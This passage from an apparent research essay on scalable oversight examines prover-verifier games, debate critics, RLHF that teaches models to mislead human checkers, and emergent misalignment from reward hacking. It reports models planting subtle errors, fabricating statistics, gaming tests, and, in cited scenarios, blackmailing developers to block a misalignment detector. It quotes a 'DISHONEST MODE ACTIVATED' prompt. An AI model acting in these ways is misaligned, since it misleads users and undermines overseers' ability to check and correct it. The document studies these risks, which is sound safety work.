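Their transcripts give some idea of what gets rewarded when critiques are selected for their effect on the judge. On five of the ten coding problems, a stronger critic helped, usually by finding a specific input on which the program fails. One of these problems asks how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*. The answerer had guessed a formula that fit the one example it was given. A weak critique tested the formula on two arms of length 1, calculated 6 steps, which matched the formula, and left the judge 59 percent sure that the program was right. The strongest critique tested the same case, asserted that the correct value was 4, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

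The researchers describe this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample. The formula does fail on that input, but the correct value is 5, made up of one step to the end of an arm, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other end. Both critiques contained a miscalculation. One won because its wrong value differed from the formula's in a case where the formula was also wrong.

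## Whether the skill works on human checkers and outside the game

All the judges in these training experiments were language models, so the debaters and critics learned to persuade one particular model. A bluff that sways that model may fail on a person or work just as well. In their prover-verifier experiment, Kirchner and colleagues also had people check the provers' solutions.

### What people caught in the sneaky prover's solutions

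The checkers were paid contractors who judged, under a time limit, whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct. Kirchner and colleagues report that the contractors judged a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly, but this share fell over the rounds. They were surprised that the prover's skill at fooling a small model seemed to carry over to people, since human verdicts played no part in its reward.

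Two of the published solutions illustrate the change. The first problem is to find how many glasses of lemonade Alex has left after he makes 120 and sells 60 percent of them. The sneaky prover's solution, from early in round 1, contained speculation about why Alex was selling lemonade and whether his relatives had pressured him, and then reached a wrong conclusion. The second problem, from round 3, is about two roommates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a $50 gallon covers 400. The prover's solution set out each step in a sensible order but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the roommates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75. A hurried reader might agree with the method and never redo the division.

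The rise in GPT-4's average ratings of the wrong solutions, described earlier, is consistent with this, and contractors' fatigue or boredom can't explain it. But the ratings don't measure how often a person misses a flaw surrounded by sound reasoning.

### A pilot that showed the rounds in order

The evidence about people comes from a pilot study that may be unreliable, as Kirchner and colleagues explain in an appendix. Ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution, and they worked through the rounds in order, from earliest to latest, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data, and they label the graph as coming from a "potentially flawed" study. The abstract presents the finding as one of the main results without this warning.

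Learning and fatigue would bias the result in opposite directions. Suppose the contractors' accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell by 10 percentage points between the first round and the last. If a month of practice had improved their accuracy by 10 points, the later errors were 20 points harder to catch, and the pilot understated the problem. If fatigue or carelessness had lowered their accuracy by 10 points, the later errors were no harder to catch.

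The same pilot provides weak evidence that fatigue was not the only cause. The ten contractors also judged solutions from the baseline provers that had no assigned role, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly over three rounds. If fatigue alone had caused the decline on sneaky solutions, accuracy on the baseline solutions would probably have fallen too. But three rounds and ten people are too few to rule fatigue out, and the baseline solutions may have become easier to judge as the contractors tired, hiding its effect.

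The main study was much better designed, but it did not include the sneaky prover:

| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Whose solutions | Sneaky prover, and provers with no role | Helpful prover, the model before training, and a model trained only for correct answers |
| Checkers | 10 | 75 |
| Time per solution | 1 minute | 45 seconds |
| Order | Earliest round first, over a month | Solutions assigned at random, at most four hours of work per person |
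| Result | Accuracy fell over the rounds | Accuracy rose over the rounds, and checking got faster |

The main study collected 15,983 judgments from contractors, each of whom saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four contractors who did no better than guessing. By the last round, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model had written before training, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

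Some of the helpful prover's solutions in the main study were wrong, but its training had penalized convincing mistakes. The study therefore measures how well people catch ordinary errors in text that a model wrote to be easy to check. It supports the claim that what convinces a small verifier also convinces people, except where the claim concerns deception. Support for that part depends on the pilot.

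A replication would need to mix the rounds at random, as the main study did. Kim and Lee's later version of the game isn't a replication, because no people checked its output.

Both studies also put people under artificial pressure. Contractors in the main study were told not to use calculators or scratch paper and that they might not have time to read everything. With five minutes and a calculator, most adults would catch the error in the painting problem. Kirchner and colleagues used the time limit to make easy problems hard to check, and it's unclear how well this models an expert who has plenty of time but can't follow the work.

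If the effect on people is real, the game protects the verifier better than it protects people. The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's solutions after every round, while the contractors in the main study never found out whether they had judged correctly. A developer could show people the verifier's score along with the solution, but Kirchner and colleagues leave it to future research to find which kind of help works best.

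### Training with no opponent

A developer who avoids sneaky provers and debate will probably still train the model on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people without anyone asking it to.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two models of human judgment, trained either on the verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected in their study of persuasive debaters or on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs and earned reward if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose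 this rule because people in a pilot had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged the output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

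| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

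The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They spent the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and slightly longer on the programs after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

The trained reading model invented authoritative-sounding statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people had to rely on testing it. One of its programs passed every test the checker wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the program from before training.

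When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and people accepted the remaining wrong output far less often. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correctness, but they also counted it as an error when people rejected a right solution. The two results need not conflict, because a solution that nobody can follow causes many of these errors without persuading anyone of something false.

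### Missing text in the RLHF experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in this experiment's code when they started building on it, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all.

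A model in this position can't learn to be right, and its reward doesn't reflect whether it is. It can only learn to sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but the original drop in accuracy as the reward rose also depended on the older model or its prompt.

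The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task.

In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software commonly shortens its inputs, and that only the largest companies can afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source. One commenter accepted that a faulty RLHF setup can produce a misleading model, but objected that the original paper presents its setup as standard practice.

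The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. It doesn't show that the corrected model would be harmless to people, because Chandna and colleagues had no people judge its answers. The corrected model was still wrong 28 percent of the time, and its wrong answers could have become more convincing. If, for example, people accepted 45 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent after it, the number of answers out of 100 that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 23 to 18, even though each wrong answer had become more likely to be accepted.

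The evidence supports a narrower result. When a model can't find the truth, or its judge can't recognize it, training on approval can teach the model to mislead, and what it learns can work on people it never trained with. As in the hard cases for oversight, the judge couldn't check the answer, but a model that knows more than its overseer would have the option of telling the truth.

### Which kind of training misleads people least

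The studies with human checkers don't allow a clean comparison, but together they suggest that a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a method without a liar in it:

| Way of training | Effect on people who checked the output | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with no opponent | They accepted many more wrong answers | Both the model and its reward lacked information needed to find the right answer |
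| Reward for correct answers only, grade-school math | They made nearly twice as many errors | Stopping the training earlier might have kept the solutions readable |
| Prover-verifier game, helpful role | They became more accurate and faster | Easy problems from a single data set |
| Prover-verifier game, sneaky role | They became less accurate | Small pilot with the rounds in order |

Debate is missing from the table because the trained debaters described earlier faced only model judges, and the human judges saw only untrained ones.

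The prover-verifier game has a clear advantage over the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the misleading answers came from the model that a developer would have released. In the game, one role writes misleading solutions that nobody plans to use, while the other role's output became easier for people to check. Such training is also not the only source of persuasive skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that current models changed people's political attitudes more than champion debaters did and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

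Wen and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that practice on deliberate deception prepares a checker for unintended errors. They tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been nearly perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them on a secret cue, but it did little better than guessing on the models from their RLHF experiment. A model that doesn't know its answer is wrong may have no internal sign of deceit for a probe to find. The sneaky provers' verifiers read the solution itself, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests testing those verifiers on errors that no model was asked to make.

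### One model in both roles

Confining deception to one role helps only if the deception stays in that role. OpenAI's helpful and sneaky provers are one model given two different prompts, as are DeepMind's answerer and critic. Both roles use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every update that makes the sneaky role more convincing also changes the model that plays the helpful role.

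The helpful and sneaky roles may interfere with each other. The helpful prover's accuracy rose during most of each round but fell toward the end, as the sneaky prover was perfecting its wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because the two roles share weights. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the helpful prover had begun to mislead on purpose.

A model can learn to keep two roles apart if the prompt always tells it which one to play. But it may also learn something more general, such as that making false claims look true earns reward. That could affect its behavior under prompts that mention neither role.

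### How learned cheating can spread

The nearest evidence comes from models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where they could earn the reward without solving the problem. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many others.

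MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable largely prevented it from becoming misaligned in other ways, though it still cheated. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is a system that breaks rules, while a model that cheats with permission learns only to do what the prompt allows.

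Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass these tests only by cheating, for example by ending the program before they ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then put them in scenarios where they might misbehave. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it can use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misalignment.

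Models that learned to cheat without permission misbehaved more than models that never learned to cheat. Models whose training prompt permitted cheating, with a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case," misbehaved about as much as those that never learned to cheat.

The permission apparently has to be in the prompt. Jose and Stastny also tried to persuade a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had received no permission. Inoculation prompting isn't fully reliable either. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it in the models they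 tested.

In these experiments, both MacDiarmid and colleagues and Jose and Stastny trained single models to cheat on code, with no debate opponent, sneaky prover, or judge to persuade. As of September 2026, none of the related studies that Jose and Stastny review trained debaters or provers and then looked for wider misalignment. Kirchner and colleagues evaluated their provers only on grade-school math.

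### What the sneaky prompt permits

OpenAI's sneaky prover did have a kind of permission to deceive. Its prompt begins with a request to help a user learn grade-school math. The line "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED" follows, with a request for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, as a study aid "to help me understand the problem better." Under the prompt's instructions, the model must not point out the flaw, since that would make the exercise useless, and it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

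This resembles an inoculation prompt because the user has asked for the error and has an innocent reason for wanting it. A model trained this way might learn only to plant errors on request. But the prompt also describes the behavior as dishonest and instructs the model to hide it. Kirchner and colleagues don't present the wording as a safeguard against wider misalignment, and they published it in 2024, before the research on inoculation.

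The case for worrying comes from an experiment that Jose and Stastny describe as the first example of emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. A sneaky prover similarly writes flawed mathematics without mentioning the flaw. The main difference is that its prompt asks for the flaw, and the inoculation results suggest this could matter a great deal.

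By the same reasoning, the debate critic may be in a worse position. When DeepMind's critic attacked right answers, it went against its usual prompt, which looks more like cheating. Kenton and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, but it made no difference to how the critic played. If inoculation works for debate as it does for code, though, that prompt might be safer, because a critic that attacks a right answer would then be following its instructions. Debaters who must defend an assigned side are similarly permitted to argue for a wrong answer. Jose and Stastny point out that inoculation can also make a model learn the bad behavior faster, but this would hardly matter for a sneaky prover, which is meant to become good at it.

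### Discarding the liar

A developer could avoid depending on any of this by never releasing a model trained in the sneaky role. Removing the sneaky prompt isn't enough, because the weights stay the same. OpenAI's game makes it fairly easy to keep the released model separate. Both players start afresh each round, so the sneaky role's only lasting contribution is wrong solutions for training the next verifier. The last round has no next verifier, so the developer could train a final prover in the helpful role alone, against the finished verifier, and delete all the other provers.

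Kirchner and colleagues trained attackers to play only the sneaky role, which shows that a model can learn one role without the other. Keeping the roles in separate models throughout training would take more computation, since the developer would have to train two provers in each round.

In Kim and Lee's version, only the translator plays a sneaky role, so a developer could finish with a round that trains only the faithful translator.

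Keeping the two roles in separate models is harder in debate, because the critic has to improve along with the answerer throughout training. A developer could train two models side by side and release only the answerer, at a higher cost. The released model would then lack the critic's training in inventing flaws, but an answerer that speaks again after the critique still gets practice in aggressive persuasion, as DeepMind's three-turn runs showed.

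Deleting the sneaky prover also means giving up its possible use in training critics. To keep that use, a developer would have to store and run a model trained to deceive. The model wouldn't need to talk to users, but its output would be used to train other models, and any wider misalignment would be most likely to appear in it.
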